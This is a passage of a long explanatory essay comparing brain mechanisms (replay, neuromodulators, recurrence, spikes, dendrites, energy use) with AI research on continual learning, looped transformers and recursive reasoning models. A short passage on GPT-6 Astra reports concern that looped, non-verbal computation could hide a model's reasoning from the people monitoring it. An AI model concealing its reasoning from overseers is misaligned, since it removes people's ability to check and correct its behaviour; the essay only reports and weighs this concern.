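Researchers have observed replay directly. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and McNaughton found that place cells that had been active together while a rat explored tended to be active together again when it slept. *A hidden Markov model for decoding and the analysis of replay* reports that replay runs about 20 times faster than the original experience in the hippocampus and 5 to 10 times faster in the cortex. A ten-second run therefore takes about half a second in the hippocampus. (The forward sweeps that may help rats plan are also sequences of place cells, but they occur while the rat is deciding where to go.)

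Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues tested whether replay matters for memory by interrupting it in rats, in an experiment published in 2009. The rats had to learn which three arms of an eight-arm maze contained food. For an hour after each day's training, a computer detected ripples, the brief bursts of hippocampal activity in which most replay occurs, and stopped each one with an electrical pulse. These rats learned more slowly than rats that received similar pulses just after the ripples had ended. This is good evidence that something in the ripples strengthens memory. But the pulses stopped all the activity in a ripple, so the experiment doesn't prove that replay passes particular memories to the neocortex.

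### When should a brain learn, and how much?

A learner also has to decide which experiences deserve a lasting change. Brains do this partly with neuromodulators, chemicals that affect large groups of neurons at once. In a common simplified model, the change in a synapse is

change = η × M × (activity before the synapse) × (activity after it)

Here η is a learning rate and M is the neuromodulator's signal. If M is zero, the connection doesn't change, even when the neurons are active together.

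For dopamine, M is roughly the reward received minus the reward expected. A monkey that expects three drops of juice and gets five has a dopamine signal of +2, which strengthens whatever led to the extra juice. If it gets the three it expected, the signal is zero and there is nothing to learn. Zador and colleagues add that dopamine signals vary more between brain regions than a single number can capture. Noradrenaline signals arousal and novelty, while acetylcholine affects the timing of changes in the cortex and hippocampus. Acetylcholine is high during waking and low in deep sleep, which may help the hippocampus switch from recording experiences to replaying them.

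AI training has partial equivalents. Reinforcement learning also strengthens actions that turn out better than expected, and common training algorithms adjust the step size for each weight. But developers normally set the overall learning rate on a schedule, regardless of what the model is processing. The model usually stops learning once it is in use, so such a signal would have nothing to control.

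### Are notes and long prompts a kind of memory?

Zador and colleagues consider long context windows and document retrieval workarounds because neither changes what a model has learned. Fine-tuning (further training on specialised data) does change it, they note, but can damage older knowledge. They also link hallucination, the confident invention of facts, to models' lack of episodic memory, which is a record of particular experiences. People who have never done any plumbing know that they haven't, but a model has no record of what it has and hasn't done.

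Rao and colleagues add that models often miss information in the middle of a long input, and that retrieval can return documents that are on topic but misleading. They propose a separate memory where the model would store mainly events it failed to predict. An offline "sleep" phase would then replay pieces of these events in new combinations to train the model.

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to people with amnesia, who know the distant past and the present moment but nothing in between. The comparison fits a model without notes. A model that keeps notes is closer to the opposite of Molaison, because it can look up what happened yesterday, but practice improves it only as far as its notes describe what it learned.

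Defenders reply that this may be enough for most work. An agent that records a mistake and reads the note before its next attempt will behave much like one that has learned from the mistake. Its notes are also easy to inspect, correct and delete, which is not true of changes to billions of weights.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tests this reply by comparing eight methods, mostly on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Some methods rewrote the model's instructions or notes after each stage of experience. Others changed its weights, including self-distillation, which trains the model on new material while keeping its answers close to those of its previous version.

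| Test | Rewriting instructions or notes | Changing weights |
|---|---|---|
| Three unrelated tasks in a row | The best-known gain, almost 40% on financial questions, nearly vanished in the next stage | Self-distillation ended at or above the starting score on all three |
| Facts that changed on Wikipedia | Learned the most new facts, but the score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 | Self-distillation cut the score on unchanged facts from 0.30 to 0.15, while reinforcement learning learned some new facts without such a loss |
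| Predicting share prices from company reports | Failed to carry over to later years | Self-distillation reached about 62% on later years, where guessing scores 50%, but reinforcement learning got worse |
| Chains of three tasks in an email program | A model with 32 billion parameters rose from 32.4% to 46.5% | The 8-billion-parameter model rose from 0% to 40% |

Each method that did well on one test had trouble with another. The comparison supports the critics' view that notes can't always replace changes to the weights, but it also shows that changing the weights causes problems of its own. In the email test, the smaller model learned by imitating a stronger one instead of from its own experience. Qwen3-8B is also far weaker than a frontier model and ran without its reasoning mode. A stronger model may write more useful notes and be better at ignoring irrelevant ones.

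### Protecting old knowledge

The best-known attempt to copy the brain's solution protects important weights instead of replaying memories. When a mouse learns a skill, some of its synapses grow and stay enlarged through later learning. If researchers shrink those synapses again, the mouse loses the skill. This inspired the method that Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, call elastic weight consolidation. While the network learns task B, it minimises

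L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*_A,ᵢ)²

L_B is the loss on task B, θᵢ is a weight, and θ*_A,ᵢ is its value after task A. Fᵢ estimates how much task A depends on that weight, and λ sets how much the old task matters. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value like a spring, which is stiffer for more important weights.

In the penguin example, the robin's score depends on w₁ but not on w₂, so F is 1 for the first weight and 0 for the second. The penalty holds w₁ at 1 and lets w₂ move freely to −1, which makes both scores right. If both weights were penalized equally, with λ = 2, they would settle at 0.75 and −0.25. Robins would then score 0.75 and penguins 0.5, so the network would have partly forgotten one fact and only half learned the other.

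Kirkpatrick and colleagues, who were mostly at DeepMind, tested the method on handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled differently for each task, and on sets of ten Atari games. They counted human-level play at one game as 1 point, so the maximum was 10. A network with ordinary training stayed below 1 point because it kept forgetting earlier games, whereas the protected network learned to play several. A 2025 replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues, also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed on digit tasks that the method reduces forgetting but slightly slows new learning.

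Kirkpatrick and colleagues had dismissed replay as impractical for large numbers of tasks, because the stored data would grow with every task. But it has proved very effective for language models. In *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026), a 2-billion-parameter model learned to manage computing resources in several stages. Without protection against forgetting, it ended up no better on one series of tasks than a program that copied the answer to the most similar training example. Replay nearly eliminated the forgetting and brought the model's performance close to that of a model trained on everything at once. Storage may be less of an obstacle than it seemed in 2016, but privacy rules can prevent a company from keeping old data.

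Some of the forgetting in language models also has a simpler cause than the lack of a hippocampus. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) found that this forgetting is concentrated in the output weights for tokens that rarely appear in the new text. If a model trains only on Korean, for example, English words are almost never the right answer, so training keeps lowering their scores. A small change to the training algorithm removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Combined with replay, it removed about 80% in one test with Korean text. The change has to happen during training, because repairing the same weights afterwards recovered less than 5% of what the models had forgotten.

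It isn't clear whether scaling reduces forgetting. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) cites experiments in which forgetting during fine-tuning got worse as models grew from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. But in 2022 Vinay Ramasesh and colleagues reported that larger pretrained networks forgot less, mainly for image classifiers.

### Models that learn while they read

Other researchers let part of the network change during use. The idea goes back to "fast weights", which Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut explored in 1987 and Jürgen Schmidhuber developed further in the early 1990s. Slow weights hold general knowledge, while a second set changes quickly to store the recent past. In a simple version, the fast weights form a table of numbers, M:

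M_new = M + v kᵀ

Here k is a key, such as a person's name, and v is the value stored with it, such as their city. Multiplying M by a key returns its value, as long as the keys have standard length and don't overlap. If two keys overlap, their values blur together. A small table also fills up quickly. Zador and colleagues note that temporary changes in synapses could do a similar job to a transformer's context window.

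Test-time training goes further by running ordinary training on whatever the model is reading. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) built a transformer whose attention covers only the last 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, the model takes one step of gradient descent to predict that text better. It updates only some of the weights in the last quarter of its layers, and keeps a fixed set of weights beside them to protect what it learned in pretraining. Pretraining also runs this procedure, so the model starts from weights that a few steps can improve.

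The largest version had 3 billion parameters and trained on 164 billion tokens. It was slow to train, but with 128,000 tokens of context, it predicted text slightly better than a standard transformer and processed the input 2.7 times as fast. When Tandon and colleagues hid a password in a text of that length, however, the model found it only 6% of the time, while the standard transformer found it 99% of the time. They compare this to a student who has forgotten the words of a lecture but still understands it. The comparison is fair, but the brain also has a hippocampus for remembering details, and this model has no equivalent for text outside its 8,000-token window.

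Google's Titans adds a memory that stores surprising events more strongly. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, update the memory M after each token x by

S_t = η_t S_{t−1} − θ_t ∇ℓ(M_{t−1}; x_t)

M_t = (1 − α_t) M_{t−1} + S_t

The gradient ∇ℓ is large when the memory's prediction is badly wrong, so it measures surprise. S carries some of that surprise forward, because what follows a surprising event is often worth remembering too. η controls how long surprise lasts, θ how much the memory learns, and α how much it forgets, all depending on the input. They act roughly like neuromodulators, although the network learns how to set them instead of using inborn signals.

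Titans models had 170 million to 760 million parameters, and the researchers tested them with contexts of over 2 million tokens. On a test of reasoning over long documents, a Titans model with extra training for the test beat GPT-4, which had none. Google released no code with the paper. *Titans Revisited* (2025), an independent reimplementation, found that unclear design choices made the results hard to reproduce. In its own tests on other tasks, adding the memory gave better results than attention alone, but Titans didn't always beat established methods.

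*Nested Learning*, also from Google, introduces a successor called Hope, which passes information through a series of blocks that update at different rates. Fast blocks adapt quickly but soon lose what they learned, while slow ones keep it longer and can help restore it. Behrouz and colleagues relate this to the brain's many speeds of learning, though they copy only the stage of memory formation that happens while people are awake, not replay during sleep.

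| | Transformer | Titans | Hope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average on language and common-sense tests (1.3 billion parameters) | 53.4% | 56.8% | 58.0% |
| Finding a password in 16,000 tokens | 79.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Finding a number | 94.2% | 75.4% | 78.2% |
| Finding a long random code | 40.8% | 21.2% | 24.8% |

Hope did better than the transformer overall but was worse at finding most specific details. The many speeds contributed only part of the gain. Removing them lowered the average on reasoning tests from 58.1% to 57.3%, while removing one of the parts that lets Hope modify itself lowered it to 55.1%. But these tests hardly require lasting memory. In a more relevant test, models learned to translate two rare languages, one after the other, from material in their context. An ordinary model lost most of its new ability, while a version of Hope with three extra levels of memory kept nearly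 all of it. For other tests of continual learning, the researchers adapted existing Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. They say that catastrophic forgetting is not "solved".

Most of this research improves memory within a session rather than across a lifetime. *ATLAS: Learning to Optimally Memorize the Context at Test Time* (2025), part of the same line of work as Titans, says that typically nothing the model learns carries over once the memory is cleared. The paper therefore prefers the term "test time memorization" to "test time training".

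### What do companies do about memory?

Deployed models remember mainly by storing text. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it listed memory among the abilities that had improved. Anthropic's memory tool, which it described in 2025, is one way a model can remember. It lets the model create and edit files outside its context window and reopen them in later sessions. In an internal test of long searches, automatically removing old material from the context improved performance by 29%, and adding the memory tool raised the improvement to 39%, so the tool probably accounted for the smaller share of the gain. OpenAI's ChatGPT has drawn on users' earlier conversations since April 2025. Neither this nor Anthropic's memory tool changes the model's weights.

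Companies change the weights when they release a new version, either by training the model further or by replacing it. In October 2026 Zador and colleagues still described deployed models as generally frozen between releases. Some narrower systems are updated much more often. In September 2025 the coding company Cursor reported that it was retraining its code-completion model several times a day, using data on which suggestions programmers accepted. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. *CLaaS* (2026) describes a research system that updates a language model from feedback during use and replays past experience to limit forgetting.

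Companies also have practical reasons to keep weights fixed. Fixed weights let them test a model before release, know that customers will get the same one, and serve millions of people from a single copy. A model that learned from everyone could reveal one customer's secrets to another, or learn whatever its users chose to teach it. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from people on Twitter, was posting racist messages within a day of its release in 2016. A shared model that learned something false or harmful could pass it on to everyone who uses it, while a person would mainly affect the people around them.

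## Do feedback loops and sparse, spiking activity matter for intelligence?

Even with fixed weights, a system can work longer on a harder problem by reusing the same circuits. Brains do this through recurrence, in which a network's activity feeds back into itself. Unlike the units in a transformer, brain cells are silent most of the time, communicate in brief pulses called spikes, and do some of their computing in their branches. Critics of scaling think AI is missing something by leaving these features out.

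### Feedback in the visual cortex

When a monkey or a person looks at an object, signals pass through a series of visual areas to the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, where the pattern of activity indicates which object it is. These areas are arranged much like a stack of layers, except that signals travel in both directions. Almost every cortical area that receives connections from another area also sends some back, according to *Recurrent Processing during Object Recognition*. Zador and colleagues say that feedback connections from higher areas to lower sensory areas are at least as numerous as forward ones. In a standard transformer, by contrast, each token passes through a fixed number of layers, once each.

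Feedback could fill in hidden parts of an object or, as predictive coding proposes, carry predictions. But primates recognise objects within about 200 milliseconds, and some researchers doubted that feedback could contribute much in so little time. In *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical...*, Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019) tested whether it could, in three steps.

1. They showed 1,320 pictures to 88 people and two monkeys for a tenth of a second each, then asked which of two objects had been in the picture. AlexNet, an image network without feedback, did the same task.
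2. They picked out 266 "challenge" images, which the monkeys and people identified much better than AlexNet did, and 149 "control" images that were about equally easy for both.
3. They recorded from 424 sites in the monkeys' IT cortex and measured how soon a simple classifier could identify the object from this activity as accurately as the monkeys did.

The median was 115 milliseconds for control images and 145 for challenge images. IT cells began responding to both sets at the same time, so the extra 30 milliseconds came after the first signals had arrived. Networks without feedback also predicted the early responses much better than the late ones.

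We would expect feedback to cause a delay, but the delay alone doesn't prove that it did. In a follow-up, Kar and James DiCarlo temporarily silenced part of the monkeys' prefrontal cortex, which exchanges signals with IT cortex. MIT News' *Neural pathway crucial to successful rapid object recognition in primates* reports that the monkeys needed this loop to recognise the same difficult images. Other researchers interrupt feedback by flashing a scrambled pattern straight after a picture, which makes difficult pictures harder to recognise but has little effect on easy ones. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* linked recurrent activity in people to a shift towards more complex features in a later visual area.

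The brain almost certainly uses feedback to recognise difficult images, but a machine may not need it. Kar and colleagues found that both much deeper networks without feedback and shallower networks with feedback predicted the late responses better than AlexNet did, and suggest that repeating a computation has the same effect as adding layers. Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino (2025), in *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, compared 15 networks with 218 people on pictures of cluttered, scrambled or partly hidden objects. Larger networks did better whatever their design, and recurrence helped no more than extra layers did.

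Limited space in the skull gives the brain good reason to reuse its circuits, while an engineer can add more layers to an artificial network. Zador and colleagues object that adding layers wastes memory and energy, but this objection is about the network's efficiency, not what it can do.

### Why a fixed number of layers limits reasoning

A network can't solve a problem that requires more steps in sequence than its layers can perform. Suppose it has to repeat one operation 1,000 times: square a number and keep the remainder after dividing by some large fixed number. If the fixed number is hard to factorise, there is no known shortcut, so each squaring needs the previous result. A network with 100 layers that needs at least one layer per squaring can do at most 100 of them before it has to answer, and making the layers wider doesn't help. Adding up 1,000 numbers takes only 10 rounds, because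 the network can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on.

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this limit in terms of complexity theory. Because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, it can solve only problems that a computer can solve in a fixed number of parallel rounds, however long the input is. Most theorists believe that many ordinary problems can't be solved this way. But the limit applies to a single pass through the network, and a language model makes a new pass for every token it writes.

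Written reasoning is a kind of recurrence, with text as the feedback connection. A model can do the first squaring, write down the result, read it back in at the first layer and do the next. With 100 layers and 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the chain of computation can be up to a million layers long. In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time, provided their written reasoning can grow polynomially with the length of the problem. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues found in 2024 that writing out the steps made shallow transformers far more accurate at repeated squaring and similar tasks.

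This connection is narrow, though. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most 17 bits, while the activity inside the network consists of thousands of numbers. Attention gives the model access to its activity for earlier tokens, but each layer can use only what the layers below it produced, so a result from the top layer can get back to the bottom only through the written token.

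Wang and colleagues call written reasoning "a crutch" because it is slow and a single bad step can ruin the rest. These are fair complaints about speed and reliability, but they don't show that a language model can't reason for long. Written reasoning also lets people read at least some of what the model is doing, which hidden loops don't.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Wang and colleagues, most of them at the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence, built an alternative that reasons without words. They based their Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) on the brain's feedback loops and on the tendency of higher cortical areas to work more slowly than lower ones. It has two modules:

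1. The fast module updates its state several times while the slow module's state stays the same.
2. The slow module updates once, using the result, and gives the fast module a new starting point.
3. After a few of these cycles, the model proposes an answer. In training, it also adjusts its weights at this point.
4. It keeps its internal state and goes through the process again to improve the answer, up to 16 times.

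The researchers tested HRM on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. HRM has 27 million parameters and trained on about 1,000 examples, which they expanded by rotating grids and swapping colours. It scored 40.3%, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a far larger language model.

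ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, then examined the model. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that the model scored 32% on hidden puzzles, which is still impressive for such a small model, and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's researchers also tested it on the public puzzles, changing one part of the model at a time.

| Change | Effect on the score |
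|---|---|
| Replacing the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size | Came within about 5 percentage points of HRM |
| Letting the model refine its answer once instead of never | Up 13 percentage points |
| Training with up to eight rounds instead of one | About doubled |
| Training only on examples from the test puzzles, without other puzzles | Down from 41% to 31% |

HRM's two-speed hierarchy, its most distinctively brain-like part, contributed little. Most of the gain came from the outer loop that refines the answer. That loop is also a form of recurrence, and *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) concludes from later analyses that recurrence may explain most of HRM's success. But the loop mattered mainly during training. A model trained with refinement scored over 15 points higher than one trained without it, even when both had only one pass to answer, so longer thinking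 at test time can't explain the difference.

HRM is also less general than its score suggests. It identifies each puzzle by a code that it learned in training, so it can't attempt a new puzzle until someone has trained it on that puzzle's examples. A person or a language model can use the examples without further training.

### Removing the biology

In *Less is More* (2025), Samsung researcher Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau simplified HRM's design. She complains that HRM's biological arguments make it hard to tell which parts help and why. Her Tiny Recursive Model uses a single two-layer network. It keeps track of the question, its current answer and some numerical working notes, and repeatedly updates the notes and the answer.

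With 7 million parameters, the new model scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that it won the competition's top paper award. On Sudoku-Extreme, where models are trained on 1,000 hard puzzles and tested on 423,000 new ones, a 5-million-parameter version solved 87.4%, compared with 55.0% for HRM. Returning to two separate networks lowered the score to 82.4%, and looping fewer times lowered it to 73.7%.

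The largest drop came from restoring one of HRM's more brain-like features. HRM adjusts its weights using only the last steps of each loop, which saves memory. Wang and colleagues also considered this more biologically plausible, because the brain probably can't trace an error back through a long series of past states. When Jolicoeur-Martineau trained her model in a similar way, its score fell to 56.5%. Most of its advantage over HRM on Sudoku therefore came from a less brain-like training method.

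*Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (Liu, 2026) reports that loops can also do harm, because later loops sometimes overwrite correct deductions or even undo a finished solution. Adding a connection that learns how much of each update to keep brought a 7-million-parameter model to 97.9% on Sudoku-Extreme, and the model kept improving past 20,000 steps. On ARC-AGI-2, it reached 13.6% with two guesses per puzzle.

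These are real gains in ability for tiny networks, at least on puzzles where each deduction makes the next one possible. But the networks still need a lot of computation for their size. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reusing weights reduces the number of parameters but not the number of steps, and that on ARC-AGI these models also run on many altered copies of each puzzle and pick the most common answer.

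### Looping a language model

The same idea works in language models. A looped transformer passes each token through some or all of its layers several times before predicting the next token. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) argues that these loops can imitate written reasoning inside the network. In its experiments, adding depth by repeating a four-layer block improved performance on basic reasoning tasks 1.19 times as much as adding depth with new layers.

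*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) introduced the Ouro models, which have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and run their layers four times. They matched ordinary models with up to 12 billion parameters on many tests. Controlled experiments indicated that looping made the models better at combining facts but didn't increase how many they stored.

However, running every layer four times takes about four times as much computation. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Loop the Loopies!* that a 2.6-billion-parameter model with four loops should therefore be compared with an ordinary model of about 10.4 billion parameters. By that standard, matching a 12-billion-parameter model means getting roughly the same performance from the same amount of computation.

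Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured the trade-off directly with 116 training runs. They described a looped model by the size of the ordinary model that would predict text equally well after the same amount of training data:

N_effective = N_once + r^φ × N_loop

N_once is the number of parameters the model uses once per token, N_loop is the number in the looped layers, and r is the number of loops. φ measures how much repeating a layer helps, where 0 means no benefit and 1 means as much benefit as adding a new layer. The estimate was 0.46.

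One of the paper's designs has four ordinary layers and four that run four times. Running it takes as much compute as running 4 + 4 × 4 = 20 different layers. With φ at 0.46, it performs like a model with only 11 to 12 layers, because 4^0.46 is about 1.9 and 4 + 1.9 × 4 is about 11.6. In the paper's own example, a looped model with 410 million parameters performs like an ordinary one with 580 million but takes as much compute to train as one with a billion. Better connections between the loops raised φ to 0.65, still below 1.

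This is strong evidence against looping as an efficient way to improve text prediction, though the models were small. Prediction may not be the best measure of what loops do. Schwethelm and colleagues cite earlier comparisons with equal computation in which looped models did worse on knowledge but as well or better on reasoning. That makes sense, because looping adds steps for long deductions but no storage for facts.

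Gao and colleagues got a better overall result with just two loops. They compared their 20-billion-parameter model, Loopie, with an ordinary 30-billion-parameter model trained on the same 800 billion tokens. Loopie was behind at first, overtook the larger model after about 600 billion tokens, and stayed ahead on the average of eight tests. The two models took the same time to train, although the researchers estimate that Loopie did about 42% more computation. It made up the time because storing fewer layers let it use the chips more efficiently.

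Adding more loops brought diminishing returns. *Parcae* (2026) likewise reports that the benefit of extra loops at test time levels off. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) describes the controlled evidence as mixed. Looped models do better than ordinary models with the same number of parameters, but in one study they did worse than ordinary models of the same depth when researchers chose the best size and amount of data for each.

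Recurrence may already have reached frontier models. Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, The Information reported that the model used "recurrent depth", another name for looping. 机器之心's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, an article from a Chinese AI news site, says the report caused alarm because loops might hide a model's reasoning from the people monitoring it. Pachocki responded that the depth of computation in current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which would make any looping modest. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, thought Astra's shorter written reasoning more likely came from making fewer mistakes. In November, the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which uses a looped transformer, according to 新智元's *Loop大爆发！中国团队打响AI架构翻身仗* (2026).

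None of these loops does quite what the cortex does, because they start afresh with each token and pass results forward only through attention and the text itself. Older recurrent networks carried their full state from one word to the next. Transformers replaced them largely because they can process all the words of a training text at once instead of in order. In *Recurrent Looped Transformer*, Zhang (2026) proposes restoring this recurrence alongside a part that still works in parallel. The chain of computation would then grow with every token, but Zhang says the gains in reasoning have yet to be established.

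### Computing with spikes

A unit in a transformer outputs a number every time the network runs. A neuron instead adds up its inputs over time and sends a spike when the total reaches a threshold. In a simple model,

V_new = λV + Σ wᵢsᵢ

V is the neuron's voltage, and sᵢ is 1 if input i has just spiked and 0 otherwise. wᵢ is the strength of input i's connection to the neuron, and λ determines how fast the voltage leaks away. When V reaches the threshold, the neuron spikes and V returns to zero.

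Suppose the threshold is 1, λ is 0.9 and each input spike adds 0.6. If the second spike arrives two steps after the first, V reaches 0.6 × 0.9² + 0.6 = 1.09 and the neuron fires. If it arrives ten steps later, V only reaches 0.81 and nothing happens. The timing of spikes can therefore carry information, as Zador and colleagues emphasise. (A conventional network can represent timing too, by receiving it as a number.)

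Spikes save energy when most neurons are silent. A conventional layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs does a million multiplications each time it runs. If only 2% of the inputs spike in a time step, an event-driven chip, which computes only when a spike arrives, does 20 × 1,000 = 20,000 additions. But a single spike carries very little information, so the network may need many time steps to convey what a conventional unit conveys in one number. After 50 steps, the spiking layer has also done a million operations, though an addition takes less energy than a multiplication.

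Spiking networks are also harder to train. Gradient descent relies on small changes in a weight producing small changes in the output, but a small change usually leaves a spike unchanged. Researchers get around this by treating the spiking threshold as smooth during training.

The best results come from small tasks with continuous input. In 2025 Alessandro Pierro and colleagues used Loihi 2, Intel's experimental brain-inspired chip, to remove noise from audio. It used 149 times less energy than a small conventional graphics chip and responded 42 times faster. The comparison favours Loihi 2, because it ran a network with most connections removed while the graphics chip ran the full one. Steven Abreu and colleagues then adapted a language model with 370 million parameters to Loihi 2. In preliminary tests it used about half as much energy as a transformer on a small graphics chip and ran up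 to three times as fast. That saving is useful but far less than 149-fold, and the model was thousands of times smaller than a frontier model.

Larger spiking language models exist, but much of their ability comes from conventional ones. In 2025 researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences introduced SpikingBrain-7B, which they built from Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary transformer, and trained on about 150 billion more tokens. It performed about as well as some open transformers of similar size, and about 69% of its units' activity was zero. On inputs of 4 million tokens it began answering over 100 times faster than a standard transformer, but that speedup came mainly from a more efficient form of attention. The team ran the model on conventional chips and estimated the energy savings from spikes instead of measuring them.

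Many leading conventional models have become sparser by using a "mixture of experts", which sends each token through only some of the weights. Zador and colleagues' objection to dense computation therefore no longer fully applies to them. Loopie, for example, uses 2 billion of its 20 billion parameters per token. The brain is sparser still, with fewer than 1% of neurons firing in any hundredth of a second if they fire 0.7 times a second on average.

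### How complicated is one neuron?

The units in artificial networks are also much simpler than neurons. A unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a simple function to the sum. A neuron receives most of its inputs on dendrites, branches that can amplify or suppress combinations of signals before they reach the cell body. In 2020 Albert Gidon and colleagues recorded dendrites in human brain tissue that responded strongly to a moderate input and weakly to a stronger one. Such a dendrite could detect that exactly one of two inputs is active, which a standard artificial unit can't do alone.

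In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London measured the difference in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*. They simulated a large neuron from a rat's cortex, gave it random input spikes at over a thousand synapses, and trained artificial networks to predict its output to the nearest millisecond. The networks needed five to eight layers to do this well. When the researchers removed NMDA receptors from the simulated dendrites, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

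The networks imitated a simulation, not a living cell, and nobody knows how much of the behaviour they copied helps an animal think. The result therefore doesn't establish that each neuron is worth a whole deep network, though people often cite it as evidence of this. Something can be hard to predict without being intelligent; it might take an enormous network to predict how a crumpled sheet of paper will fall. The number of layers also depends on the kind of network used. Aaron Spieler and colleagues later matched the same simulated neuron with a purpose-built model that had several kinds of slowly fading memory and fewer than 10,000 parameters, compared with millions in the original network. Their model used fewer than eight parameters per synapse, so dendrites may not change estimates of the brain's size in parameters very much.

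Dendrites may still be worth copying. In 2025 Spyridon Chavlis and Panayiota Poirazi gave artificial networks dendrite-like branches, each receiving only some of the inputs. These networks matched or beat ordinary ones on several simple image tasks with far fewer trainable parameters. Nobody has yet shown a similar benefit in a large language model.

### Comparing the energy of brains and models

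Zador and colleagues put the brain's power use at about 20 watts and the electricity for training a frontier model at around 50 gigawatt-hours. At that rate, a brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours by the age of 20 (20 watts × 175,000 hours). The training run uses about 14,000 times as much.

But developers can copy a trained model as often as they like, while 20 years of learning produces only one educated person. If 100 million people use the model, its training comes to 0.5 kilowatt-hours each, which is what a brain uses in 25 hours. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) also counts the energy the rest of the body needs while a person learns, for a total of about 100 watts. Over 25 years that comes to 22 MWh, about the energy needed to train a model with 10 billion parameters. However, the 50 GWh figure covers only the training run, without the failed experiments before it or the electricity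 for answering questions afterwards.

A language model can use less energy than a brain to answer questions. People speak about 200 words a minute, so a 20-watt brain uses about 6 joules per word. Olin-Ammentorp found that 12 language models on data-centre chips used clearly less than this. A 50 GWh training run would add another 6 joules per word if spread over 30 trillion words, which is probably not many for a model with hundreds of millions of users.

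The figure of 6 joules can make models look more efficient than they are, because a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. If it writes 1,000 words of reasoning for every word of the answer, each word of the answer takes about a thousand times as much energy. People can think without producing words, and an hour of human thought takes 72,000 joules however few words result. A fair test would compare the energy that a person and a model need to finish the same task equally well.

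The models' efficiency also depends on serving many people at once. A chip uses much of its energy moving weights out of memory, and it can use each weight for a whole batch of requests once it has loaded it. Olin-Ammentorp models the energy per token as

E = m + k/b

Here k is the energy for loading the weights, b is the number of requests in the batch, and m is the energy for processing each request. If k were 10 joules and m were 0.1, each token would take 10.1 joules for a single user, but only 0.2 joules for each of 100 users served together. The brain, which serves one user, doesn't need batches because its synapses both store information and compute with it. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that they hold 59 to 590 terabytes, at least 200 times the memory of the largest of 170 AI chips.

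Chips are approaching the brain's energy efficiency on the arithmetic itself. The same paper estimates that the brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per second per watt. Most of the 170 chips were below that range, but some that use numbers with very few bits had reached its lower end. The comparison is rough because a synapse does more than multiply two numbers.

### When does efficiency become ability?

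Spiking and dendrites are mainly ways to compute more with fewer resources. Conventional computers can simulate both, as Beniaguev and colleagues did with dendrites, so neither gives a system an ability that a large enough conventional network couldn't have. Recurrence does add an ability, because a fixed stack of layers can do only a limited number of steps in one pass. Critics were right that general intelligence needs some way around that limit, but written reasoning already provides one, and looping through the layers can provide more steps within each token.

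Sparse activity may help a network that learns continually keep memories of similar episodes separate, as it does in the hippocampus. This memory benefit is a better argument for sparsity than energy savings, though it doesn't require spikes.

Saving energy can also make an ability practical. A data-centre chip that draws 700 watts would empty a 2-kilowatt-hour robot battery in under three hours, even without counting the energy the robot needs to move. The robot could send its camera images to a data centre instead, but the delay would matter when it has to react quickly, such as when a glass starts to slip. A single robot also can't batch its requests with those of other users, as a data centre can. The case for brain-inspired chips, like many other objections to scaling, is therefore strongest for machines that have to act in the physical world.

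## How well do systems built on brain principles perform?

If AI lacks mechanisms that brains have, adding them should let a system do things other systems can't, or do the same things with much less data or energy. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model is weak evidence for this, since its most brain-like parts contributed little to its scores. But researchers have also built systems around whole theories of the brain, and they have been borrowing single ideas from neuroscience for even longer.

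### Where did AI's brain-like ideas come from?

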